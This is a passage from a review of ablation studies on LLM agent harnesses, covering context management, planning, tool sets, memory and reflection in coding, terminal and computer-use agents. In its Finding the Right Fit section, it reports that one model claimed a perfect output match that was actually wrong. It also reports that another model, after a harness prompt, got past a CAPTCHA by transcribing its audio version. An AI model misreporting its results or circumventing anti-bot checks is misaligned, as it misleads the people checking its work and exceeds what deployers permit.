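Fan and colleagues kept one agent loop fixed and changed one module at a time, because swapping whole harnesses can't show which module causes a difference. They tested Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters and Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

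The study tested 22 settings on each of eight model-benchmark pairings, or 176 in total. Twenty of the 22 combined five ways of managing the context with four window sizes. Of the other two, one switched off planning and one replaced the tools with a plain shell. Each setting was run only once per task, so small differences could be run-to-run noise.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label what the agent was doing at each step, such as searching for the bug, editing the code or running tests. Three people labelled a sample of 200 trajectories themselves and agreed with about 94% of the model's labels. With the labels, readers can see how a module changed the agent's work as well as its score.

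### Five ways to handle a growing history

The five strategies differ in what the harness does when the history approaches the limit of the context window:

- With no management, the harness keeps sending the whole history, and the run ends with an error once the history no longer fits.
- Elision replaces old tool outputs with short stubs that give the length of the missing text. The model's own messages stay. To see an output again, the model has to reread the file or rerun the command.
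- Elision with recall also saves the removed outputs to disk and puts a reference number in each stub. The model can use that number to request the exact text.
- Summarisation has the same model, in a separate call, condense the older messages into a running summary of the goal, the files touched, the errors so far and the next step.
- The combined strategy uses elision, recall and summarisation in stages.

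Suppose the usable window is 100,000 tokens. The combined strategy does nothing until the history reaches 60,000 tokens. It then keeps the system prompt, the task and roughly the most recent 30,000 tokens unchanged, and replaces large tool outputs in between with stubs. If the history still exceeds 85,000 tokens, the harness summarises the oldest part of that middle section. The three simpler strategies each use only one method of saving space, and apply it only when the history reaches 85,000 tokens.

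### How much context management adds

Context management made a large difference with a small context window and little difference with a large one. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified in per cent, averaged over the four models.

| | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0 | 34.3 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
| Elision | 44.9 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Elision with recall | 45.7 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
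| Summarisation | 46.3 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| Combined | 45.7 | 49.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Average gain from management, in points | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Almost all of the gain from context management at 32,000 tokens came from preventing overflow. Without management, 78.7% of runs exceeded the window and ended in an error. No runs overflowed under any of the four management strategies, which solved 45.6% of the tasks on average. If the overflowing runs would have succeeded at that rate, preventing overflow would add 0.787 × 45.6 ≈ 35.9 points, close to the measured gain of 35.7. At 128,000 tokens, only 8.7% of unmanaged runs overflowed, so preventing overflow could help much less. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 to 2.8 points as the overflow rate fell from 61.0% to 12.1%.

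The trajectories support the same explanation. With the smallest context window and no context management, the median SWE-bench run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and most runs ended while the model was still looking for the bug. With management, the medians rose to between 50 and 180 turns, and the agent went on to edit and test the code. The mix of activities at any given turn stayed much the same, so context management let the agent continue the work it was already doing.

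Context overflow can make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. With a 32,000-token window and no context management, Nemotron 550B solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks and Nemotron 30B solved 9.4%. With summarisation, they solved 58.4% and 23.8%. The larger model tends to take more turns (a median of 70 against 39 in the largest window), so it fills its context window more often.

The gain at 128,000 tokens averaged 2.7 points, but it also varied by model. Nemotron 550B still gained 5.4 to 7.6 points from context management, and Fan and colleagues found all four gains statistically significant. For Mistral, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.2.

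The choice among the four managed strategies mattered more for cost than for success. Averaged over all models and both benchmarks, the combined strategy was the cheapest at every window size, because early elision often made a summary unnecessary. But with Nemotron 550B and a 32,000-token window, summarisation alone was cheaper, at $1.25 per SWE-bench task compared with $1.45 for the combined strategy and $2.57 for elision.

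*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with older models. It compared elision, which removes old tool outputs, with summarisation in SWE-agent, where tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4% of SWE-bench Verified with its full history, 54.8% with elision and 53.8% with summaries. Either method cut the cost roughly in half, and a hybrid of the two was cheaper still. But shortening the history can also lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with elision and to 31.4% with summaries.

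Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, report a clearer case of harm. They added modules to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, where an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing compiled one. Context compression lowered the score by 4.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed detailed requirements the agent needed later.

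Two other figures make this explanation less certain. Compression cut the average run from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen and from 142 to 54 with DeepSeek, so the agents may have lost points by stopping too early, for whatever reason. The module had a budget of 350,000 tokens, but Qwen's input without compression averaged only about 38,000 tokens per step, so most runs probably never came near the budget. The module also replaces any very large tool output with a short preview and a file path. This may have lowered scores more than shortening old messages did, but the experiment doesn't test the two separately.

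### Recall of removed text

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, adding recall to elision made no difference, even though it let the model get back anything that the harness had removed. Elision with recall scored higher than plain elision in 15 of 32 matched comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in three.

The models rarely used recall, and in 36 of the 64 settings where it was available for the context experiments, they never called it. They averaged 0.54 calls per task with the smallest context window and 0.007 with the largest. Most calls came from Nemotron 30B, the weakest model. It used recall most on Terminal-Bench with the smallest window, averaging 4.3 calls per task, and solved three fewer of the 89 tasks there than it did with plain elision.

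A coding agent needs recall less than many other agents do, because it can usually reread a file or rerun a test. The recall tool's description recommended doing so where possible, which may have further reduced how often the agent used the tool.

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, found that models recall more when they can see the state of their own context. Their system, VISTA, shows the model a dashboard with the size and age of each block of text and the space remaining. The model decides which blocks to move to an archive and can read them back later. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks involving material such as emails and spreadsheets, Gemini-3-Flash solved 38 tasks with the full system and 28 without the dashboard. With the dashboard, it archived fewer blocks (69 rather than 255) and made more retrievals (105 rather than 57).

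The benefit of recall depended on the task. When the agent kept the dashboard but could not recover archived text, it solved only four fewer tasks on LOCA-Bench, a difference that could be chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over many documents, the same change lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 43.3%. Xu and colleagues gave the agent a very small window there, so a document found early often had to leave the context before the model wrote its answer. Recall is more useful when the window is small and old evidence is hard to find again, and neither is usually true for a coding agent with a 128,000-token window.

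### Planning kept a weak model working

Fan and colleagues tested planning with the largest window and the combined context strategy. The table shows their results on SWE-bench Verified with the stored plan and its reminders turned on.

| | Pass rate, off → on | Cost per task, off → on | Median turns, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 5 → 40 |
| Nemotron 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 27 → 33 |
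| Nemotron 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 108 → 74 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 68 → 53 |

Planning raised the pass rate of only one model, Nemotron 30B, by 11.6 points. Without planning, the model usually stopped almost immediately. It made no edit to the code in 68.6% of its runs, and in most of those it was still looking for the bug when it stopped. With planning, it made no edit in only 27.8% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, planning raised its pass rate by 4.5 points, or four tasks.

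The content of the plans may not have produced this gain. In a harness that stops when the model makes no tool call, the required first call to the planning tool and the repeated reminders could prevent an early exit by themselves. A reminder to keep working until the bug was fixed might have produced much of the gain, but the experiment had no such control.

Planning mainly saved money for the two strongest models, cutting the cost of a SWE-bench task by about 30% with Nemotron 550B and 32% with Mistral. According to the step labels, most of the turns it eliminated were checks made after an edit. The models were about as likely to find and change the right file as they were without planning, but they stopped testing sooner.

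Fan and colleagues describe the lost checks as redundant. Most of them probably were, but pass rates also fell slightly, by 2.0 points with Nemotron 550B and 0.4 with Mistral. Both drops are well within the rerun noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the two models lost 1.1 and 2.2 points, also too little to be significant. Since all four changes are in the same direction, there may be a small real loss, but detecting it would take many reruns.

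The results for Nemotron 120B don't fit either pattern neatly. Planning made its SWE-bench runs somewhat longer and more expensive without raising its pass rate. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut off some of its longest runs and lowered the cost by about 26%, but left the pass rate unchanged.

### A shell in place of dedicated tools

The effect of the tool set varied even more between models. With only a shell, the agent had to use commands for everything it had previously done with tools for reading, searching and editing files. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

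| | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Nemotron 30B lost 15.0 points on SWE-bench because it kept calling tools that had been removed. Fan and colleagues attribute these calls to patterns learned in training. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The 15-point loss therefore reflects a mismatch between the model's training and the harness at least as much as the usefulness of file tools. A harness that answered each mistaken call with a list of valid tools might have prevented some of the loss.

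When Nemotron 550B had only a shell instead of dedicated tools, its pass rate on SWE-bench rose by a statistically significant 3.6 points and its cost per task fell by about half. It made larger changes in fewer steps. Its largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it re-edited a file fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task. With a shell, the model can combine several operations in one command or script, while the dedicated tools split the same work into many small calls.

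Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with all the tools, but its score fell 23.2 points when it had only a shell. About a third of its shell-only runs (32.8%) ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. Among its unsolved tasks, the share in which it never reached the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. But on Terminal-Bench, it solved six more tasks with only the shell. Even with all the tools, it had used the shell for 72% of its actions on files and code there, compared with 40% on SWE-bench, so losing the other tools affected it less.

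A strong model can therefore depend heavily on its tools, and a high score in one harness is weak evidence of how well the model will do without them. The ablation also can't isolate which change hurt Mistral's performance, because it removed the file tools' safeguards along with the tools and changed the instructions in the prompt.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite with two other strong models. When they gave mini-SWE-agent four file tools in addition to its shell, its ProgramBench score rose by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Writing an entire program involves creating and revising many files, so dedicated file tools may help more there than in a small repair. But the models differ too, so the task may not fully explain the opposite results.

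### Adding several modules at once

Fan and colleagues changed planning and the tool set separately, starting from the same full harness each time, so these experiments don't show how the two affect each other.

Hu and colleagues tested each of their modules alone and then all of them together. The best single addition was subagents designed for ProgramBench, which raised the score by 5.9 points with Qwen and 4.5 with DeepSeek. These subagents studied the original program, compared its behaviour with the new one's, and reviewed the result before submission. More general subagents, for jobs such as software architecture and writing tests, lowered the score, while planning raised it slightly.

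With every module switched on, the score rose from 42.9 to 50.3 with Qwen and from 45.1 to 51.4 with DeepSeek. That was higher than with any single module and within about two points of Claude Code. The full harness seemed to correct the basic agent's tendency to examine the original program too often in some tasks and too rarely in others. In one task, the basic agent ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved and passed only 25% of the tests, while the full agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. In another, the basic agent looked at the original program only three times before writing its own version and passed 62%, while the full agent looked 45 times and passed 75%.

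But the full harness scored only about 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than the specialised subagents alone. It also included context compression and the general subagents, which had both lowered the score when added by themselves. Hu and colleagues didn't test combinations of more than one module but fewer than all, so a harness with just the file tools and the specialised subagents might have scored higher.

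Liu, whose Shapley values ranked tool use first and planning last, tested combinations of five modules: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each module was a block of instructions added to the prompt. Liu ran all 32 combinations on HotpotQA with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and used the smaller version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Liu also tested two small Qwen2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a selection of the combinations. Scores are F1 on HotpotQA and the share of correct answers on GSM8K.

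| | Tools only | Best subset tested | All five modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA (average of ten runs) | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools only) | 0.177 |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools and reflection) | 0.372 |
| Qwen 3B, HotpotQA | 0.226 | 0.226 (tools only) | 0.161 |
| Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools only) | 0.218 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 (tools, reasoning and reflection) | 0.24 |

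With Haiku, every combination scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra modules neither helped nor hurt.

Liu emphasises that in every setting, some smaller set of modules did at least as well as all five. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If no module had any effect, each of the 32 possible subsets would be equally likely to score highest, so the full agent would come first only one time in 32. Most rows in the table also come from a single run of 100 questions, and the gap for Llama 70B was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

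The result for Llama 8B on HotpotQA is stronger. The tools-only agent beat the full agent in eight of ten runs (p = 0.023). Without the run that first drew attention to it, p = 0.046. The interference is therefore real for that small model and short task.

The most unusual finding in the study is a three-way effect among tools (T), structured reasoning (S) and reflection (R). Adding either reasoning or reflection to the tools lowered the HotpotQA score, but adding both nearly restored it. To measure how much the three modules gain from being together, beyond what single modules and pairs would predict, Liu calculated:

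I(T,S,R) = v(TSR) − v(TS) − v(TR) − v(SR) + v(T) + v(S) + v(R) − v(∅)

Here v is the score with the listed modules and v(∅) is the score with none. Using the scores from the first run:

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 − 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 − 0.047 ≈ 0.175

The effect's 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, so it could be almost zero. Liu calls it exploratory, and on GSM8K it was close to zero. The formula adds and subtracts eight noisy scores, including the unusually high first result for tools alone. Replacing the four scores that include tools with their ten-run averages reduces the effect to about 0.09. Averaged over ten runs, the three modules together scored 0.220, slightly below tools alone.

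Liu also warns developers against adding modules one at a time and stopping when none of them helps, because a module that hurts alone may help in a larger combination. But Liu's example is wrong. Liu states that on GSM8K, such a search would stop at tools alone, with a score of 0.22, but adding reflection raised the score to 0.33 in the same experiment, so the search would have continued. The warning may still be right for other tasks.

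### Planning and reflection in video games

In games, too, the same modules helped one model and did little for another. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B on 12 video games, from Super Mario to StarCraft II. Each model played with no extra module, with reflection, with planning and with both. The study ranked the eight combinations of model and modules on each game and averaged the ranks. GPT-4o's average rank improved from 3.3 with no modules to 2.2 with both. Llama's average rank was 6.4 with no modules, 5.6 with reflection, 6.2 with planning and 6.1 with both.

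Even for GPT-4o, the benefit depended on the game. Using both modules raised its score from 34.5 to 81.4 in the farming game Stardew Valley and from 0 to 50 in Minecraft. In Her Story and Darkest Dungeon, it did best with neither module. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, it scored 85.3 with reflection alone but only 52.8 with reflection and planning together.

Llama 3B's results are weaker evidence about the modules than the ranks suggest. With every combination of modules, it scored zero in five games and exactly 20 in a sixth. No module could show an effect in these six games, half of the total, because the model played too poorly for one to matter. Park and colleagues suggest that extra modules made the prompts too complex for the small model. That is possible, but the model also scored at the bottom of the scale without them.

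Nemotron 30B, the weakest model in the coding study, gained the most from planning, but it could already repair some of the code. A module can help a weak model when it corrects the fault that limits the model, but a plan is of little use if the model can't carry out the steps.

### Ablations of a computer-use agent

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of an agent that operates desktop programs by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. The agent's harness, built at Huawei on the openJiuwen software, scored 93.5% with Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model.

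The ablations removed three parts of the harness in turn. The first inspects the computer before the agent acts, loads advice about the programs involved and checks whether the task is possible. The second manages the agent's state by keeping the last three screenshots, warning about unsaved work and showing how many actions remain. The third checks each action and returns a fresh picture of the window.

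| Part removed | Tasks | Score with it | Score without it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection before acting | 50 | 50 | 47 | 6.0 |
| State management, only the latest screenshot kept | 93 | 83.2 | 77.1 | 6.6 |
| State management, every screenshot kept | 93 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 5.5 |
| Checks after acting | 49 | 49 | 47 | 4.1 |

Each result comes from one run on a chosen set of tasks, and the sets differ, so the losses don't show which part matters most. The tests of inspection and checking are also biased, because the full agent had a perfect score on the tasks they used and the reduced agent could only tie or do worse. A second run of the full agent might well have failed a task or two. One of the two tasks lost without the checks had also failed in an earlier run of the full agent.

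Without the inspection module, the agent still recognised all 14 impossible tasks, although recognising them was one of the module's main jobs. It lost three possible tasks. In one, it wrongly decided that an image couldn't be converted. In the other two, it missed a convention spelled out in the loaded advice, such as that "the current directory" meant the folder open in the terminal. The useful part of the module in those two cases was this written advice. Yu and colleagues say they wrote most of the rules in the system prompt after seeing the agent fail, so some of the harness's advantage may be specific to tasks like those in the benchmark.

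Removing the checks after each action had a clearer effect on the agent's behaviour than on its score. On 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP, the model made up for the missing checks by requesting 195 screenshots rather than 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. Neither of the two lost tasks failed because of a missing check, since the model still verified its work, though it needed an extra step each time.

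## Modules that change behaviour more than success

In the coding ablations, planning changed how long strong models worked and how often they tested their edits, but it hardly changed how many tasks they solved. Studies of memory, supplied plans and reflection have found similar results in other agents, though not always for the same reason. An agent may ignore what a module provides, or it may follow it closely and get the same result it would have without it.

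### Memories that the agent rarely used

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) tested three memory systems with mini-SWE-agent and the model GPT-6 Luna. The agent worked through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified one at a time, taking each project's tasks in chronological order so that lessons from earlier repairs could help with later ones.

MemGovern has a fixed library of cards that summarise past bug reports and repairs from GitHub. The agent can search it and open cards in full. Mem0 extracts facts from the agent's conversation after each task and puts the best matches into the prompt for the next one. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles and a list of stored skills to every model call, and the agent can open the full entries. Xu and colleagues ran Mem0 in two settings, one of which also allowed memories to cross between projects, but the agent never used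 that option. They ran each configuration four times and compared the resulting 8,000 attempts with memory to 2,000 attempts without it.

| | Pass rate | Difference from no memory, in points (95% interval) | Extra cost | Relevant entries | Entries acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 73.0% | | | | |
| MemGovern | 73.4% | +0.40 (−0.70 to 1.50) | 9% | 15.1% | 3.95% |
| Mem0, project memory only | 72.8% | −0.20 (−1.50 to 1.05) | 38% | 1.4% | 0.51% |
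| Mem0, shared memory allowed | 72.7% | −0.25 (−1.55 to 1.00) | 38% | 1.4% | 0.40% |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | −0.30 (−1.50 to 0.85) | 293% | 28.5% | 4.08% |

All the pass rates are within 0.4 points of the rate without memory, a smaller difference than the variation among the four runs without memory, which ranged from 71.8% to 75.0%. The last two columns give the average share of entries in a delivery. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Repetition explains only part of this, because about half of the unused relevant entries in MemGovern and Mem0, and 90% in TencentDB, contained information new to the agent.

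When the agent did act on a memory, the memory usually helped. Of 714 such entries, 421 improved the agent's work, 16 harmed it, 64 made no difference and 213 had an unclear effect. In one run, a MemGovern card led the agent to repair a faulty subset check in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The bug report also described an equality error, which the agent did not fix despite the card's advice, and the task failed. In another run, a TencentDB skill about a different bug led the agent to the wrong component, but the agent recovered and solved the task.

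Memory helped in 383 attempts, and 89 of those (23.2%) still failed. That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because about 27% of all attempts failed. It is more revealing to look at which tasks memory helped with. In 260 of the 383 attempts, the agent had solved the same task in all four runs without memory, so there was almost nothing to gain. Another 79 were on tasks it had never solved without memory, and 73 of them failed again. The remaining 44 were on tasks with mixed results, and 30 of them succeeded. Suppose memory deserves full credit for those 30 successes and for the six on tasks the agent had never solved before. The gain would be:

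36 / 8,000 = 0.45 percentage points

Such a small benefit would hardly show in a pass rate. In most attempts, memory didn't noticeably change the agent's behaviour, and its main effect was on cost. Much of that cost looks avoidable, because TencentDB's principles and lists made up about 95% of the text it delivered but only 5 of its 143 helpful entries. However, the lists also led the agent to full skills, which supplied most of the other helpful entries.

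### How an AI judge decided what counted as use

Xu and colleagues built MemUse to find out whether the agent used a memory. In MemUse, a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reads the trajectory and labels whether each memory entry was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, whether it influenced an action, and what followed from that action. The second model's input included the correct patch for each task but not whether the agent had passed.

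Influence is the hardest label to assign, because an agent may do what a memory recommends for some other reason. The judge's instructions illustrate this with a memory that a function called fetch() needs a delay between retries. The agent first sees the memory at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7. The right label depends on what happened at step 4:

- If the agent had already planned to add the delay, the memory gets no credit.
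- If the agent had only wondered whether the retries needed a delay, the influence is undetermined.
- If the agent had only printed the code, it acted on the memory, even though a capable model might have worked out the fix itself.

A memory entry counts as helpful only if later evidence, such as a test of the behaviour it shaped, shows a benefit. Passing the task isn't enough. Separate software rejects the judge's verdict if the judge hasn't read all the steps it needed to. Most rejections happened when the judge declared a memory unused too early.

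These checks show that the judge read the evidence, but not that it interpreted it correctly. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge agreed with human readers. The judge also couldn't determine the effect of 29.8% of the entries the agent acted on, and the figure for TencentDB was 41%.

The rule for influence can both miss and overstate the effect of memory. Advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it matches ordinary practice, so a memory that made the agent generally more careful could leave no trace and count as unused. The rule also counts a detail as memory's influence when the agent would have discovered it a few steps later anyway. Deleting individual memories and rerunning the task would address both problems but cost far more.

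Some of MemGovern's cards also came from discussions of the same bugs that are in the benchmark. One recommended the same fix as the official one, and three others produced 7 of MemGovern's 84 helpful entries. MemGovern might therefore be less useful on new problems. None of this affects the pass rates. They came from running the benchmark's tests, so they would be just as flat if the judge had mislabelled many entries.

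### Plans and the default trap

Memory made little difference because the agent seldom acted on it. A plan, however, can control what an agent does and still seem unimportant when it is removed. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) demonstrated this in *The Default Trap* on 160 tasks in which the agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. The tasks came from simulated retail and airline customer service and from AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel and banking tasks.

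For each task, Li and colleagues prepared a pair of plans that differed only in their stated priority. In one travel task, the first step of one plan was to investigate the ratings of some Paris hotels, and the first step of the other was to investigate their prices. They ran the agent with each plan and with no plan, and recorded which lookup it made first.

In Retail, the model GPT-5.6 Luna chose lookup A in 90.89% of runs with plan A, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with plan B. Let p(z) be the probability of choosing A under condition z, with ∅ for no plan. Adding and subtracting p(∅) gives an identity:

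p(A) − p(B) = [p(A) − p(∅)] + [p(∅) − p(B)]

90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64

The left side is the effect of switching the priority, and the first bracket is the effect of having plan A instead of no plan. Removing plan A changed the choice by only 6 points because the agent usually chose A anyway. That change could not have exceeded 15.1 points, the distance from 84.90% to 100%. Removing plan B, which went against the agent's habit, changed the probability of choosing B by 91.41 points.

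The other pairings of model and task type showed the same pattern. Switching from plan B to plan A changed the probability of choosing A by 67 to 99 percentage points, while removing plan A changed it by 6 to 24. Li and colleagues use the term "default trap" for the mistake of concluding from the smaller number that the plan has only a weak influence.

The default can be arbitrary. In another experiment, A and B were the first and last records in a customer's list of orders or reservations. Without a plan, Luna chose A in 96.7% of the Retail runs, but when Li and colleagues reversed the list, it never chose A. Removing plan A changed how often Luna chose A by 3.3 percentage points with one list order and by 100 with the other, although the plan, the model and the records were the same.

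A null result from removing a module shows that the agent did about as well, or behaved similarly, without it, but the module may still influence the agent when it is present. The strongest models in the ablation by Fan and colleagues, for example, could still plan without the planning module, so their steady pass rates are little evidence of what would happen if the module supplied a bad plan. Removing a module measures how much it adds to what the agent does by default. A developer worried about a faulty or malicious plan needs to measure how much the agent responds to the module, which means replacing the module's content.

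The plans in these experiments were given to the models as instructions, so the results mainly show that models follow explicit priorities. A single sentence stating the priority had nearly the same effect as the full plan in most customer-service comparisons. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether planning several steps ahead is useful.

Li and colleagues also ran 40 tasks to completion with three models, for 1,080 runs. Success rates with a plan were between 19.4 points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one. In Retail and Airline, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and every 95% interval included or touched zero. There were only 15 Retail and 13 Airline tasks, so those intervals don't rule out effects that a developer would care about. The largest drop was in AgentDojo, where Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in all 36 runs without a plan and in 29 with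 plan B. Those runs covered 12 tasks, so the drop might not hold for others.

The effects on success were small partly because the design used two priorities that were both acceptable ways to begin. With Gemini on the Airline tasks, the plans raised token use by 48% and 53%, while success was 30.8% without a plan and 30.8% and 33.3% with one.

### Planning, reflection and retrieval in single-cell biology

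Planning also changed the agent's process in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025). The benchmark has 50 tasks in which an agent analyses measurements from individual cells, for example to identify cell types or combine datasets. The ablations ran Grok 3 beta in a single-agent ReAct loop and in AutoGen, a harness that divides the work among several agents.

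Without planning, both harnesses needed many more rounds of interaction. Performance fell in AutoGen but rose in ReAct, perhaps because a fixed plan interfered with ReAct's step-by-step decisions. Across the benchmark's combinations of model and harness, code quality tracked task completion much more closely than plan quality did. AutoGen with DeepSeek-R1 wrote plans that scored as well as those of the best models, yet its success rate was 66% lower. More detailed prompts also improved plan and code scores but did not significantly raise success.

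Removing reflection clearly hurt AutoGen, and Liu and colleagues rank reflection as the most valuable module. But their ablation also ended the run at the first code error, so the agent could not fix even a simple mistake. The result shows that an agent needs to be able to try again after an error. A test of reflection itself would have to return the error message to the model and leave out only the instruction to reflect on it.

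Retrieval more clearly improved results. When Liu and colleagues turned off the agent's access to external documentation, success fell by 14 percentage points in AutoGen (7 of the 50 tasks) and 26 in ReAct (13 tasks). In one task, the agent could no longer set up Hotspot, a specialised analysis tool, because it left out a required argument. Removing the rules about which AutoGen agent speaks next had no effect on success.

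### Steps that the model starts and steps that the harness causes

After an error, a model may attempt a repair on its own initiative or because the harness asks for one. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by labelling each important step as taken by the model unprompted, taken by the model after a message from the harness, or performed by the harness. The study compared ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but one ran in OpenHands and the other in Pi. The runs contained 192 signs of failure that the agent could act on, and the model started 180 of the responses unprompted. Most often it diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, which worked in 116 of 133 cases.

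The harness openJiuwen has a reflection module that prompts the model to re-check every requirement before finishing. Kimi K3 received this prompt in 54 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. The prompt led to extra testing but didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues examined. In one task, Kimi had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It had built a faulty test that compared different frames, and after the prompt it spent seven more turns using the same test. It reported a perfect match, but 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

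A time limit on shell commands did decide whether Kimi passed one task in TUA-Bench, a benchmark of general terminal use. The task was to move some text in an image. In both openJiuwen and Pi, Kimi started the image editor GIMP using a script with no quit command. Pi's shell had no default time limit, so Kimi received nothing further and the run ended after 40 minutes. openJiuwen's shell stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed.

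The model did the repair here, but only because the harness reported that something had gone wrong. A harness can make a repair possible without initiating it, so the fact that models started 180 of the 192 responses doesn't mean they deserve 94% of the credit for recovery.

Simple prompts occasionally change the result too. When an answer was unfinished, openJiuwen sometimes prompted the model to continue. This happened in 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 120 TUA-Bench tasks, and in one of them it led the model to succeed where it had failed in both Pi and another harness, DSH. The model had reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and had asked the user to solve it. After the prompt to continue, it transcribed the audio version and got through. This counted as a success on the benchmark, though a company deploying the agent might have preferred that it leave the CAPTCHA to the user.

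The choice of harness greatly changed some models' overall benchmark scores. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in Pi. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and read only a few matched pairs, so their examples suggest reasons for these gaps but don't measure how much each contributes.

### Memory across dependent tasks

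There is also evidence that memory can improve success substantially. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that replacing active memory with only a long context cut task completion on MemoryArena from over 80% to about 45%. Du concludes that having memory often matters more than the choice of model.

Those figures don't fit the benchmark's main results, published in *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Average success ranges from 9% to 20% across methods, and no method exceeds 60% in any single area. Du's figures are therefore weak support for memory unless someone can trace them to a specific experiment.

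MemoryArena does contain better evidence. Its tasks span several sessions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. An agent might buy a camera in one session and a compatible lens in the next. In the web-search tasks, each session adds a condition that the final answer must satisfy. With GPT-5 mini, success on those tasks was 6% when the prompt contained the full history, 24% with Mem0 and 28% with BM25, a standard keyword search that retrieves relevant passages from the history. The histories averaged 122,000 tokens, and He and colleagues suggest that the model struggled to use so much text and repeated its early mistakes.

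The advantage didn't extend to every area. In physics, success was 50% with the full history and 25% with Mem0. No method solved any of the group-travel tasks. Averaged over the benchmark's five areas, GPT-5 mini scored 16% with the full history, 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems and 17% to 20% with retrieval methods. The full-history agent could also see everything from earlier sessions, so these results compare ways of supplying memory rather than memory with no memory.

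Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, report a larger average gain for MemoryLake, the memory system their company makes. It scored 20.5%, compared with 13.6% for the next-best option, the full history. But the result depends on small samples. MemoryLake solved 12 of 20 physics tasks, and the full history solved 9. On 20 of the web-search tasks, MemoryLake solved four, Mem0 three and the full history two. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim that the lead is statistically significant.

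A memory system also needs a model that can use it. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several kinds of memory on MemoryArena with Qwen3-8B, a small model. On group travel, every version scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit, so low that differences between memory systems could hardly show up. On the same task, GPT-5 mini scored 52% with its full history in He and colleagues' tests.

### When a change in behaviour changes success

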